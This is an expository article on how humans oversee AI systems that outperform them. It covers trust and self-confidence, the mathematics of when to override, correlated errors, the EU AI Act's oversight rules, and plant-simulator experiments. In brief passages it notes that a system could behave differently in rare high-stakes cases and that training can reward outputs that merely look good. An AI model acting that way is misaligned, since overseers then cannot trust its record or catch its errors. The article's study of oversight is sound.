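# Human Self-Confidence and Reliance in the Oversight of AI That Outperforms Its Overseers

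## What an overseer weighs before accepting or overriding an AI system

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a person can accept, change or stop what an AI system produces. Psychologists and engineers first studied it with autopilots and industrial controllers, and more recently with chatbots and other AI systems. In the most common form, the person looks at each output, forms their own view, and then either accepts the output or overrides it, replacing it with their own answer or action.

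Suppose a reviewer judges whether factual statements are accurate and is right 75% of the time. She supervises an AI system that does the same job and is right 95% of the time. When they disagree about a statement, she can override the system's verdict. The system is more likely to be right, and if its mistakes are independent of hers, it is right in about six out of seven such disagreements. But her job is to catch its rare errors, and this may be one of them.

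*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) formalizes the choice between accepting and overriding an AI system. The person picks either their own answer or the system's, and earns 1 if the chosen answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They therefore do best by picking whichever answer is more likely to be right in each case. But people usually cannot know whether a particular recommendation is correct, because an accuracy figure like 95% is an average across many cases.

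### Trust, self-confidence and reliance

Two beliefs affect the reviewer's choice. Trust is her belief that the system will do the task well. Self-confidence is her belief about how well she can do the task herself, or how likely her own answer is to be right. These beliefs can vary independently. For example, she may think highly of the system and still be sure that it is wrong about the town she grew up in. Reliance is a behaviour rather than a belief. She relies on the system when she acts on its output, whatever she thinks of it.

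Much of this vocabulary comes from Lee and See's 2004 review of automation research, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Beliefs about a machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and the operator's self-confidence can all intervene, so an operator may trust an automatic controller and still not switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that someone may also distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway.

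*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's scores on a trust questionnaire with how often they followed an AI system's advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. How much overseers say they trust a system is therefore a weak guide to how often they will follow its advice.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed science and logic questions with a chatbot that had secretly been assigned an answer to defend each time. For one group, the chatbot was wrong on four questions in a row, and the students saw the correct answer after every conversation. In a survey at the end, they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. Yet on the fifth question 61% of them had taken its answer, up from 35% on the fourth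 among those it disagreed with.

Self-confidence probably explains the jump. The researchers chose each student's first four questions from those the student had answered most confidently, and the fifth from those the student was least sure of. Across the whole experiment, average confidence was 91% on the early questions and 21% on the last. Students with no idea of the answer followed an advisor they thought was poor. This sometimes led them to the correct answer, since the researchers had the chatbot defend it to about half of the participants on the last question.

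### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Whether reliance is a mistake depends on who is right, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | The person accepts | The person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **The system is wrong** | Over-reliance | Justified override |

Overseers over-rely on a system when they accept its output although it is wrong, and under-rely on it when they reject output that is right. Rejecting a wrong output guarantees the right answer only when there are just two possible answers. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis can replace it with another wrong one.

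Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse, and their examples show that both errors have long histories. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Lee and See argue that to avoid both errors, a person's trust should match what the system can do. They divide this match into three parts. Trust is well calibrated when its level fits the system's capability. It has good resolution when differences in capability produce corresponding differences in trust. It has specificity when it varies by function and over time, so a person might trust a system on dates but not on quotations, or trust it less when conditions change.

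Raees and Papangelis describe a stricter test that recent experimenters often apply, in which the person must tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Suppose the reviewer in the opening case accepts everything. Her overall level of trust fits a system that is right 95% of the time, and the final verdicts are 20 percentage points more accurate than hers would be alone. But she fails the stricter test, because she over-relies on the system every time it makes an error. Raees and Papangelis regard blanket compliance as inappropriate even where it raises accuracy. That seems right if her job is to catch errors, since she catches none, but it is much less obvious that she is doing anything wrong if her job is only to get as many verdicts right as possible.

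### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

To do better than blanket acceptance, the reviewer needs to know which of her own answers to stand by. Psychologists distinguish two qualities of a person's confidence. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated person is 80% confident in each of a set of answers, 80% of them are right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) describes one common measure of sensitivity, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence is uninformative, and 1 means it separates the two perfectly.

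Three imaginary reviewers show how the qualities can part. Each judges 100 statements and gets 75 right.

| Reviewer | Stated confidence | Well calibrated? | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75% on every answer | Yes | 0.5 |
| Ben | 100% on his 75 right answers, 99% on his 25 wrong ones | No | 1.0 |
| Carla | 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 60% on the other 50 (30 right) | Yes | 0.7 |

Ben's numbers follow an example in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026). He is massively overconfident, but anyone who knew how he reports confidence could pick out every mistake he makes. Ana's confidence matches her overall accuracy, but it doesn't help an overseer decide which of her answers to accept.

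Suppose each of them oversees the system that is right 95% of the time. If Ben takes his own confidence at face value, he overrides the system whenever they disagree, because 99% is more than 95%. Ana never overrides it, and neither does Carla if she knows only its overall accuracy. But if Carla learns that the system is right only 80% of the time on some type of statement, she has grounds to override it there when she is 90% confident and to accept its answer otherwise. Ana would still have no grounds to override it, because she is 75% confident about every statement. The same two qualities matter in any confidence score the system attaches to its output.

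A person's ability to do a task limits how well their confidence can distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, consider someone who answers two-choice questions purely by guessing. Half of the answers will be right, but only by luck, so the person has no basis for being more confident in those than in the wrong ones. The evidence that lets a person answer well also lets them sense when they have done so. As a task moves beyond an overseer's ability, the overseer therefore tends to lose both accuracy and the ability to notice that loss.

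### When the system is the better judge

An outmatched overseer supervises a system that is more accurate than they are at the task. When they disagree with the system, it is more often a sign that they have made a mistake than that the system has. In most supervision between people, the supervisor is the more accurate one, so a senior accountant's disagreement with a trainee is a sign that the trainee has made a mistake.

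Nor can she easily find out how good the system is by comparing its answers with her own. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the arithmetic for questions with two possible answers and independent mistakes. If the person is right with probability *a* and the advisor with probability *b*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

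agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

The reviewer and her system agree 72.5% of the time (0.7125 + 0.0125). If she takes the rate of agreement as the system's accuracy, she will conclude that a system that is right 95% of the time is slightly less accurate than she is at 75%. Even a flawless system would agree with her only 75% of the time, because the formula can be rearranged as *a* − (1 − *b*)(2*a* − 1), which never exceeds *a* for anyone who does better than chance.

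An overseer who knew that her own accuracy was 75% could infer from 72.5% agreement that the system's accuracy was 95%. People seem to do something roughly like this. Pescetelli and Yeung asked volunteers to judge which of two boxes held more dots, then gave them advice from several computer-generated advisors. Even volunteers who never learned the right answers could tell better advisors from worse ones. The researchers attribute this to volunteers giving more weight to agreement or disagreement when they were confident themselves. The method breaks down when person and advisor tend to make the same mistakes, because the person takes each shared mistake as evidence that the advisor is right.

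The straightforward remedy is to tell overseers the right answers afterwards, and it has a large effect. In Jones and colleagues' summary figures, people given this feedback followed a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the right one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. Outside the laboratory, feedback is often missing. People tend to consult AI about things they do not already know. The results of financial or career advice arrive late and have many causes, and some historical or political questions never get a settled answer. An overseer can therefore work for years and learn little about when to overrule the AI.

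### Checking an answer and producing one

An overseer may not need to produce answers as well as the system does, as long as they can check them. Someone who couldn't solve a hard Sudoku can confirm a finished grid in a minute by looking for repeated digits. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) note in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for supervising very capable AI, that developers already take advantage of the fact that people find it easier and faster to rate a model's answers than to write good ones.

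How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one depends on the task. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) contrasts Sudoku, which is easier to check than to solve, with computer code, which may be simple to write but take a great deal of work to prove free of security flaws. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that checking is sometimes harder because a producer needs only one acceptable answer and can choose an easy one, while a checker must judge whatever answer it is given, including borderline cases.

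Expert work is often hard to check. Judging whether a statistical analysis suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the analysis, according to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses research that people delegate to AI agents. The checker also has to reconstruct the reasoning behind the work, which someone who did the work themselves would already know. Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. They expect supervision to get harder as the gap in ability between AI systems and their overseers widens, and they do not propose relying on human overseers alone for sufficiently powerful systems.

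*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some encouraging evidence, though it concerns AI models rather than people. It had models solve difficult open-ended mathematics problems and then mark the steps of their own solutions. The share of steps that a model marked correctly was consistently higher than the share it had got right. A model that approved every step would have scored the same on both, so these models were doing more than that. An outmatched human overseer also has to do better than approving everything, and their skill at producing answers does not settle whether they will.

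### Where the question already arises

AI already outperforms the typical human checker on some checking tasks. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checking system that was right on 87.7% of statements, while individual human raters averaged 75.1%. Meanwhile, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. A 2026 amendment postponed the start of this requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

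The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a way that lets its overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much. It does not oblige overseers to resist the system, but they must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it. The article warns of over-reliance but does not mention the opposite error of overriding a system that was right. It also sets no standard for how accurate an overseer must be compared with the system. It explicitly requires competence only for remote biometric identification, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

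## Theory: when a weaker judge should overrule a stronger one

The reviewer in the opening example is right 75% of the time and her system 95%. If their mistakes are independent, meaning that the statements the system gets wrong are no harder for her than any others, she is wrong in about six out of seven of their disagreements. Basic probability gives this figure and also shows when she should override the system anyway.

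### Yes-or-no judgements

Suppose both of them judge the same 400 statements as true or false. The system gets 20 wrong, and she gets 15 of those right. It gets the other 380 right, and she gets 95 of those wrong. They therefore disagree 110 times, and she is right in 15 of the 110, or 13.6%. If *h* is the probability that the human is right and *a* the probability that the system is right, the general formula is:

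P(human right, given disagreement) = *h*(1 − *a*) / [*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)]

In practice she is surer of some answers than of others. The formula applies to a single statement if *h* is her confidence in that answer before she saw the system's verdict, and if that confidence is calibrated. The result is above one half when *h*(1 − *a*) > *a*(1 − *h*), which simplifies to *h* > *a*. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should override the system only when her confidence exceeds its accuracy, here 95%.

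When deciding whether to overrule the system, the judge should use the confidence she had before seeing its answer, because the disagreement is itself evidence that she is wrong. If she was 90% sure and then learns that the system disagrees, her chance of being right drops to 32%. If she still feels 90% sure, she hasn't taken the disagreement into account.

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an economic analysis of workers who care how their use of AI looks to others, proves the same cutoff rule and adds a penalty for relying on AI. If the penalty feels as bad to the reviewer as losing 10 percentage points of accuracy, her cutoff falls from 95% to 85%. Between those two cutoffs, she rejects the system's answer even though accepting it would make her more accurate.

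The cutoff also shifts when the two kinds of error are not equally harmful. If she overrides the system in all 110 disagreements, she removes 15 errors and creates 95 new ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong output does more than about 6.3 times (95/15) as much harm as a mistaken override. At a lower ratio, she should override selectively. For example, if accepting a wrong output is three times as harmful, she should override only when she is more than about 86% confident.

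This approach depends on the judge's confidence being well calibrated. If she is overconfident, she will often overrule the system when it is right. Suppose she feels 97% sure of a set of answers but is right on only 80% of them. Since 97% is above the cutoff, she overrides the system whenever it disagrees. She expects to be right in 63% of those cases but is actually right in 17.4%. The problem gets worse as systems improve, because the cutoff rises with their accuracy. Against a system that is right 99% of the time, she would have to tell answers that deserve 99.5% confidence from answers that deserve 98%.

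She also has much less to gain from overriding than to lose. The system alone gets 380 of the 400 statements right. With perfect judgement about when to override, she could raise that to 395, and by overriding every time she would lower it to 300. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the results in between:

final accuracy = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*) × (share of wrong advice she rejects) + (1 − *h*)*a* × (share of right advice she takes)

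Both shares refer only to the cases where she and the system disagree. Suppose she rejects the system's verdict in 10 of the 15 cases where it is wrong and in 20 of the 95 where it is right. The final tally is then 370 correct, or 92.5%, which is worse than the system alone, even though she is about three times as likely to override a wrong verdict as a right one.

A second reviewer doesn't solve the problem. If another person who is right 75% of the time settles every disagreement, final accuracy is 91.9%. *Beyond AI advice* compares this kind of tie-breaking with giving people the AI's advice. When the AI is much more accurate than they are, people who readily accept its advice can do better than the tie-breaking arrangement, even if they are poor at telling good advice from bad.

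### How often overrides have to be right

A simpler test doesn't require the person's and the AI's mistakes to be independent. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) considers a person who keeps any answer that both parties gave and settles only the disagreements. It proves that if the AI is the more accurate party, the pair beats it only when more than half of the person's overrides are right, because each correct override adds one right answer to the AI's total and each mistaken one removes one.

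They connect correct overrides to the psychologist Paul Meehl's "broken leg" cases. A formula may predict very well whether someone will go to the cinema this week, but an observer who knows that the person has just broken a leg should overrule it. The danger is that people see exceptions where there are none. Campagner and colleagues' condition is, in effect, that a person finds real exceptions more often than they imagine false ones.

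They apply the test to seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in four of the seven. The percentages below follow from the counts they report.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians right when they disagreed with the AI | Overrides that were right | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
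| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 44% | 46% | 77% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 32% | 41% | 66% |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 32% | 39% | 78% |
| Lesions in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 43% | 49% | 80% |

The clinicians had some sense of when to overrule the AI, since their overrides were right more often than their disagreements with it in general. But in each of the four studies, fewer than half of the overrides were right, and the final answers were worse than the AI's.

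Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But in their data, the clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, so they seem to have lost accuracy by overriding the AI too often.

Settling a disagreement by going with whoever feels surer works badly when abilities differ a lot. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, describe experiments in which two people judged which of two brief displays contained a patch of higher contrast, and talked it over when they disagreed. Pairs of similar ability outperformed their better member, but pairs in which one person was much worse than the other did not.

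Their explanation is that a feeling of confidence combines how strong the evidence looked with how reliable the person's perception is, and a listener can't separate the two. In their model, if *s*₁ and *s*₂ measure how finely each person can tell the displays apart, the pair performs like one person with sensitivity (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2. The pair therefore does worse than its better member whenever the weaker one has less than about 41% of the stronger one's sensitivity. Under the standard conversion from accuracy to sensitivity, judges who are right 75% and 95% of the time are almost exactly at that limit. If they could share their evidence and its reliability perfectly, they would be right about 96% of the time, little more than one percentage point better than the stronger judge alone.

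### Numerical estimates

When the answer is a number, such as a forecast or a price, the person can settle on a value between their own estimate and the AI's. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the best compromise for two judges whose errors are independent and centred on the truth. If *w* is the weight on the advice, and σ²ₕ and σ²ₐ are the error variances of the human and the AI, the error variance of the final estimate is:

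(1 − *w*)²σ²ₕ + *w*²σ²ₐ

This is smallest when *w* = σ²ₕ / (σ²ₕ + σ²ₐ). With variances of 4 for the human and 1 for the AI, the best weight on the AI's estimate is 0.8, and the final variance is also 0.8, lower than the AI's alone. Under these assumptions, including the weaker judge's estimate can always improve on the stronger judge's, because independent errors partly cancel out. In the yes-or-no case, by contrast, a person who is equally unsure of every answer cannot improve on the AI's answers.

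The improvement disappears if she gives her own estimate too much weight. The pair does exactly as well as the AI alone when the weight on the AI's estimate is *w* = (σ²ₕ − σ²ₐ) / (σ²ₕ + σ²ₐ), which is 0.6 in the example. Below 0.6, the pair does worse than the AI alone. A simple average, with a weight of 0.5, has a variance of 1.25, which is far better than her own 4 but worse than the AI's 1. Whatever the two variances are, she can give her own estimate up to twice its best weight before the pair does worse than the AI alone. As the AI improves, that best weight falls and the margin for error shrinks. With variances of 9 and 1, the best weight on the AI's estimate is 0.9 and the break-even weight is 0.8. Experiments with human advisors, which a later section covers, usually find that people underweight good advice.

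Bednarik and Schultze also model a judge who overrates herself. In their example, her error variance is four times the AI's. If she believes it is only 1.5 times the AI's, she puts a weight of 0.6 on the advice, which makes her final estimate only as accurate as the AI's alone. If she believes the gap is smaller still, her final estimate is less accurate than the AI's. A judge who knows the AI is better but badly underestimates by how much should therefore adopt its estimate rather than combine it with her own.

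Errors cancel out less when they are correlated. If the overseer's errors have a variance of 4 and the AI's have a variance of 1, the best weight on her own estimate is zero once the correlation between their errors reaches 0.5.

### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

Correlated mistakes make the weaker judge less likely to be right in yes-or-no disagreements too. Suppose the statements that fool the system also tend to fool the reviewer, so she gets only 8 of its 20 errors right instead of 15. If her overall accuracy is still 75%, she is now wrong on 88 of the statements it gets right. She is therefore right in 8 of 96 disagreements, or 8.3%, down from 15 of 110, or 13.6%. The seven additional shared mistakes remove seven cases from each side, which is a much larger share of her 15 than of the system's 95.

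In all seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, the formula that assumes people's mistakes are independent of the AI's comes within about six percentage points of how often clinicians were right when they disagreed with the AI. But five of the studies used a simulated AI, which may share fewer mistakes with people than a real one.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with real models on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether a plan was unsafe or a model was lying. Groups of three raters were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. The groups were right on only 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong. They could therefore have corrected Sonnet on 12.7% of all questions, compared with almost 22% if their mistakes had been independent of Sonnet's.

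The overlap varies widely between tasks. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between people and the image classifiers of the time, compared with about 0.7 between two people. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) found that the errors of human forecasters and current language models had a correlation of 0.96 on one set of forecasting questions, but 0.22 on predictions of the results of social science experiments.

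A person who doesn't notice that their evidence overlaps with the AI's counts the shared evidence twice and makes worse decisions. Economists call this correlation neglect, and radiologists who work with AI seem prone to it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out the harm it does.

In their model, a person and an AI estimate an unknown quantity, and each has seen some of the pieces of evidence in a common pool. The model measures the quality of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. Background knowledge has precision τ₀, the person's evidence τ_H and the AI's evidence τ_A, and *T* is the sum of the three. The overlap coefficient λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A person with correlation neglect knows how good both sources are but treats them as independent. Her expected squared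 error is:

1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*²

If she and the AI had separate evidence, her error would be 1/*T*. The other term is the extra error from overlapping evidence, which arises because the AI adds less new information than she thinks and because she counts the shared part twice.

Suppose τ₀ = 1, τ_H = 2 and τ_A = 8. The evidence that the AI and the person have in common can't exceed the evidence she has, so λ can be at most τ_H/τ_A, or 0.25. At that limit, the AI has seen everything she has. The AI alone has an expected error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_A), or 0.111, and the person alone has 0.333.

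| Overlap λ | AI alone | Person with correlation neglect, using the AI | Person who combines the evidence perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.104 | 0.103 |
| 0.25 | 0.111 | 0.124 | 0.111 |

With an overlap of 0.1, double counting does very little harm and she still improves on the AI. At 0.25 she has nothing to add, but she doesn't know that, so she makes the estimate worse. She breaks even at an overlap of about 0.15.

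Amin and colleagues distinguish three regimes: impairment, when the person does best without the AI; complementarity, when the person using the AI does best; and automation, when the AI does best alone. If τ₀ and τ_H stay at 1 and 2, the AI's precision determines the regime as follows.

| Overlap λ | Impairment | Complementarity | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Never | Up to 11.6 | Above 11.6 |
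| 0.7 | Below 1.2 | 1.2 to 2.3 | Above 2.3 |
| 0.9 | Below 2 | Never | Above 2 |

A weak AI that mostly repeats what the person knows can thus make her perform worse than she would alone. An outmatched overseer is more likely to improve with the AI's help but still do worse than the AI would alone. Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, AI alone will eventually outperform a person using AI, however much their information overlaps. The second condition matters because a person who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone. But the person in the model has only one fault, and the AI would outperform her sooner if she also overrated her own evidence.

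### Failures that average accuracy hides

So far the system's accuracy has been a single number, but a system that is right 95% of the time may be nearly perfect on most cases and poor on a few. Suppose 2% of the statements the reviewer checks concern very recent events, and the system is right about only 40% of those. It must then be right about 96% of the rest. If she is still right 75% of the time on recent events, she is right in 82% of her disagreements with the system about them. If she relied on the overall figure of 13.6%, she would defer to the system in these disagreements when she should overrule it.

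She has to recognize such cases. Suppose she marks some statements as the kind the system gets wrong and overrides it whenever they disagree about a marked statement. This helps if more than about 38% of the statements she marks are of that kind. She therefore has to do much better than the 2% she would get by marking statements at random, but she doesn't have to be right most of the time. A reviewer who knows that the system's information stops at a certain date could easily reach that threshold, but one who only senses that a statement is odd might not.

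The system can help by reporting how confident it is in each case. A reviewer should then compare her own confidence with the system's calibrated confidence on that statement, not with its average accuracy. Li and Steyvers show that a less accurate system can therefore be the better partner. For example, one system might be right 93% of the time on every kind of statement, while another is right 99% of the time on four-fifths of statements and 64% on the rest. The second averages only 92%. But if it reveals which statements it is less reliable on, a reviewer who is right 75% of the time can judge those herself, and together they reach 94.2%.

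Rare failures are more worrying when the stakes are high. Suppose a system has the chance to do serious harm in one case in 10,000, and does so in half of those cases. These failures lower its average accuracy by only 0.005 percentage points, and a test on 1,000 randomly chosen cases has about a 5% chance of revealing even one. A system could therefore have an excellent record that provides almost no evidence of how it behaves in high-stakes cases, if it behaves differently in them.

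The relative harm of the two errors also changes in such cases. If accepting a wrong output is *K* times as bad as a mistaken override, the person should override when the chance that she is right exceeds 1/(*K* + 1). When *K* is 20, that is a little under 5%. A much weaker judge can therefore have good reason to stop a stronger system, at least where stopping it is safe and does little harm. But a reviewer who treats every disagreement as a possible catastrophe is back to blanket overriding, which discards the system's correct outputs in ordinary cases.

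The reviewer's disagreements are less informative if people tend to find the system's errors convincing. Shi and colleagues warn that when human evaluation becomes inconsistent, training can reward outputs that look good without being good. Suppose the reviewer notices only one of the system's 20 errors in 400 statements. If she is still right 75% of the time overall, she disagrees with the system 82 times and is right in only one of those cases. Her disagreements would then be almost worthless as a warning, although the system's average accuracy hasn't changed. Catching such errors requires a check that doesn't depend on whether the output looks right to her.

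Often nobody knows how accurate the system is on the task at hand. Byun and Wilder ask when a person can be certain that using an AI will improve on her own judgement, if she knows how often its predictions resemble hers but not how closely they track the truth. If its errors tend to run opposite to hers, she only needs to know that its predictions have at least some minimum relationship to the truth. If the errors run in the same direction, the AI must be more informative and her own judgement noisier, in proportion to how much error they share. A good forecaster may therefore be unable to safely use much of what the AI predicts, while a poor one risks less by relying on it. Byun and Wilder tried prompting models to reason differently from people, but this made the errors run in opposite directions in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

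### Information and values the system lacks

Private information is the clearest reason for a weaker judge to overrule a stronger one. The observer who knows about the broken leg may generally forecast much worse than the formula, but she can be more than 95% sure about this one evening. The cutoff rule allows for this because it compares the system's accuracy with her confidence in the particular case. She needs a specific fact that the system didn't have and that would change the answer. A general sense of knowing the field better is a weaker reason, since the system's record already reflects how it performs against people with that kind of knowledge.

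Every formula above requires that the person and the system are both trying to find the same right answer, which may not hold when they disagree about values. A content moderator and an AI system may agree about what a post says but disagree about whether the site should allow it, and the system's 95% accuracy may only measure how often it matches the labels its developers chose. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that when an AI is more accurate than a person, there is little reason to involve the person apart from ethical and legal considerations.

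Those considerations can justify an override even when the system has its facts right. A doctor might accept an AI system's estimate that an operation has a 30% chance of serious complications but still override its recommendation to operate because her patient would rather live with the condition than take that risk.

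## Plant simulator experiments: trust compared with self-confidence

An overseer who follows the cutoff rule compares her confidence with the system's accuracy. Long before chatbots, engineering psychologists studied whether people make a similar comparison when they can control a machine themselves or let it run automatically. The psychologists had volunteers run a simulated factory and introduced faults into its equipment.

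Much of this research uses terms that Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined in *Humans and Automation*, including misuse and disuse, the two errors described earlier. They define use as an operator's voluntary choice to turn automation on or off. A plant operator therefore chooses whether to do a job manually or leave it to the automation for the next few minutes, whereas the reviewer in the earlier examples decides statement by statement. Parasuraman and Riley warned that use is hard to predict because people differ widely and influences such as trust, workload and risk interact.

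### A dairy with an automatic pump

*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reported two experiments with a simulated plant. Jieun Lee later rebuilt the plant to repeat the work, and describes it in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). The operator tried to pasteurize as much milk as possible by heating it to between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius. Hotter milk burned and was wasted, and cooler milk returned to the main vat. The operator always controlled the heating by hand, but could either type in a flow rate for the pump or switch it to automatic mode, which matched the pump to the milk coming in.

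The experimenters introduced faults by making the pump run 10% faster than requested in some sessions and making its speed vary at random around the requested rate in others. They could also introduce the same two errors into the display of the pump's speed. After each run, operators rated their trust in the pump by marking a line that ran from "none at all" to "extremely high". The experimenters measured automation use as the share of time the pump spent in automatic mode.

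Muir and Moray found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even a fault that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to that component's other functions, but not to other components. Operators watched the automation more closely when they trusted it less.

Muir and Moray report a high correlation between trust and use, but it is based on very few people. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), a doctoral thesis that collects such correlations, lists two from their work, 0.71 and −0.16, each from six participants.

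In Jieun Lee's repeat of the experiment, nine of the 12 students kept the plant running throughout. Their average trust was 83 out of 100 when the display was accurate and 75 when it fluctuated at random. Yet on average they used the automatic pump between 60% and 68% of the time in all nine combinations of faults. The variation around these averages was almost as large as possible, which suggests that most of them picked one mode and stayed with it.

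### How trust falls and recovers

Lee and Moray expanded the plant to two pumps and a heater, each of which the operator could set to manual or automatic. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) summarizes the experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992. Participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. A pump developed faults on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and dropped sharply when it failed.

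Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings, which Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce. With the constants multiplied out, it is:

*T*ₜ = 0.570*T*ₜ₋₁ − 0.740*F*ₜ + 0.296*F*ₜ₋₁ + 0.062*P*ₜ − 0.013*P*ₜ₋₁

*T* is trust, *P* is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible, and *F* is a code for the size of the fault, from 1 for a 15% deviation to 4 for a 35% deviation. The subscript *t* marks the current trial and *t* − 1 the one before. In this equation, trust depends on the trust a person already had, on any fault, and on how well the plant is doing. Lee and Moray found that including even earlier trials did not improve the equation's fit.

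If performance holds steady, the largest fault lowers trust by about three points at once. If the fault lasts only one trial, trust is still half a point lower on the next trial. If the fault continues, the loss grows to about four points. Lost production lowers trust further.

This equation treats improvement and deterioration symmetrically, so it can't show whether people lose trust faster than they gain it. Yang and colleagues tested this with 75 people, who did a memory task with an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. In each of 40 trials, participants picked which of two pictures they had seen before, received the aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether it was correct and rated their trust in the aid. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more than a right one raised it.

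Trust in a good system can still grow despite this imbalance. A system that is right 95% of the time has 19 successes for every failure, so trust in it will grow as long as a failure lowers trust by less than 19 times as much as a success raises it.

Yang and colleagues found that participants' trust rose more after a correct recommendation if their own first answer had been wrong. A system that outperforms its overseer has many opportunities to gain trust this way. But these participants could work out after every trial who had been right. An overseer who never learns the right answer sees only that the system disagreed with her, and she may mistake its correction of her error for a failure by the system.

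### Adding self-confidence

Trust alone did not explain who used the automation in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment. Patton lists three correlations between trust and use from the experiment, with 18 participants, and all are slightly negative (−0.17 to −0.23). The operators' self-confidence was probably part of the explanation.

John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, therefore had operators rate their confidence in their own manual control as well as their trust in the automatic controllers. He and Moray published this work in 1994. They proposed that people tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and to take over when their self-confidence is greater. Their equation for use, which Raeth and Reising also reproduce, has this form:

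*A*ₜ = φ*A*ₜ₋₁ + α(*T*ₜ − *S*ₜ) + β*B* + random variation

*A* is the percentage of automatic control, *T* is trust, *S* is self-confidence, and *B* is the person's general bias for or against automation. The weights φ, α and β determine how much each part matters. The first term represents inertia. If φ is large, operators mostly repeat what they did on the previous trial, and a change in trust or self-confidence takes several trials to have its full effect.

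The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. This is a far better fit than trust alone achieves, but the comparison overstates the model's advantage. The model also includes the operator's previous setting, which would predict the current one well if people rarely changed settings, whatever the reason. In a further experiment with different faults, John Lee found that the model again described operators' behaviour, and that its bias term corresponded to their general attitudes to automation.

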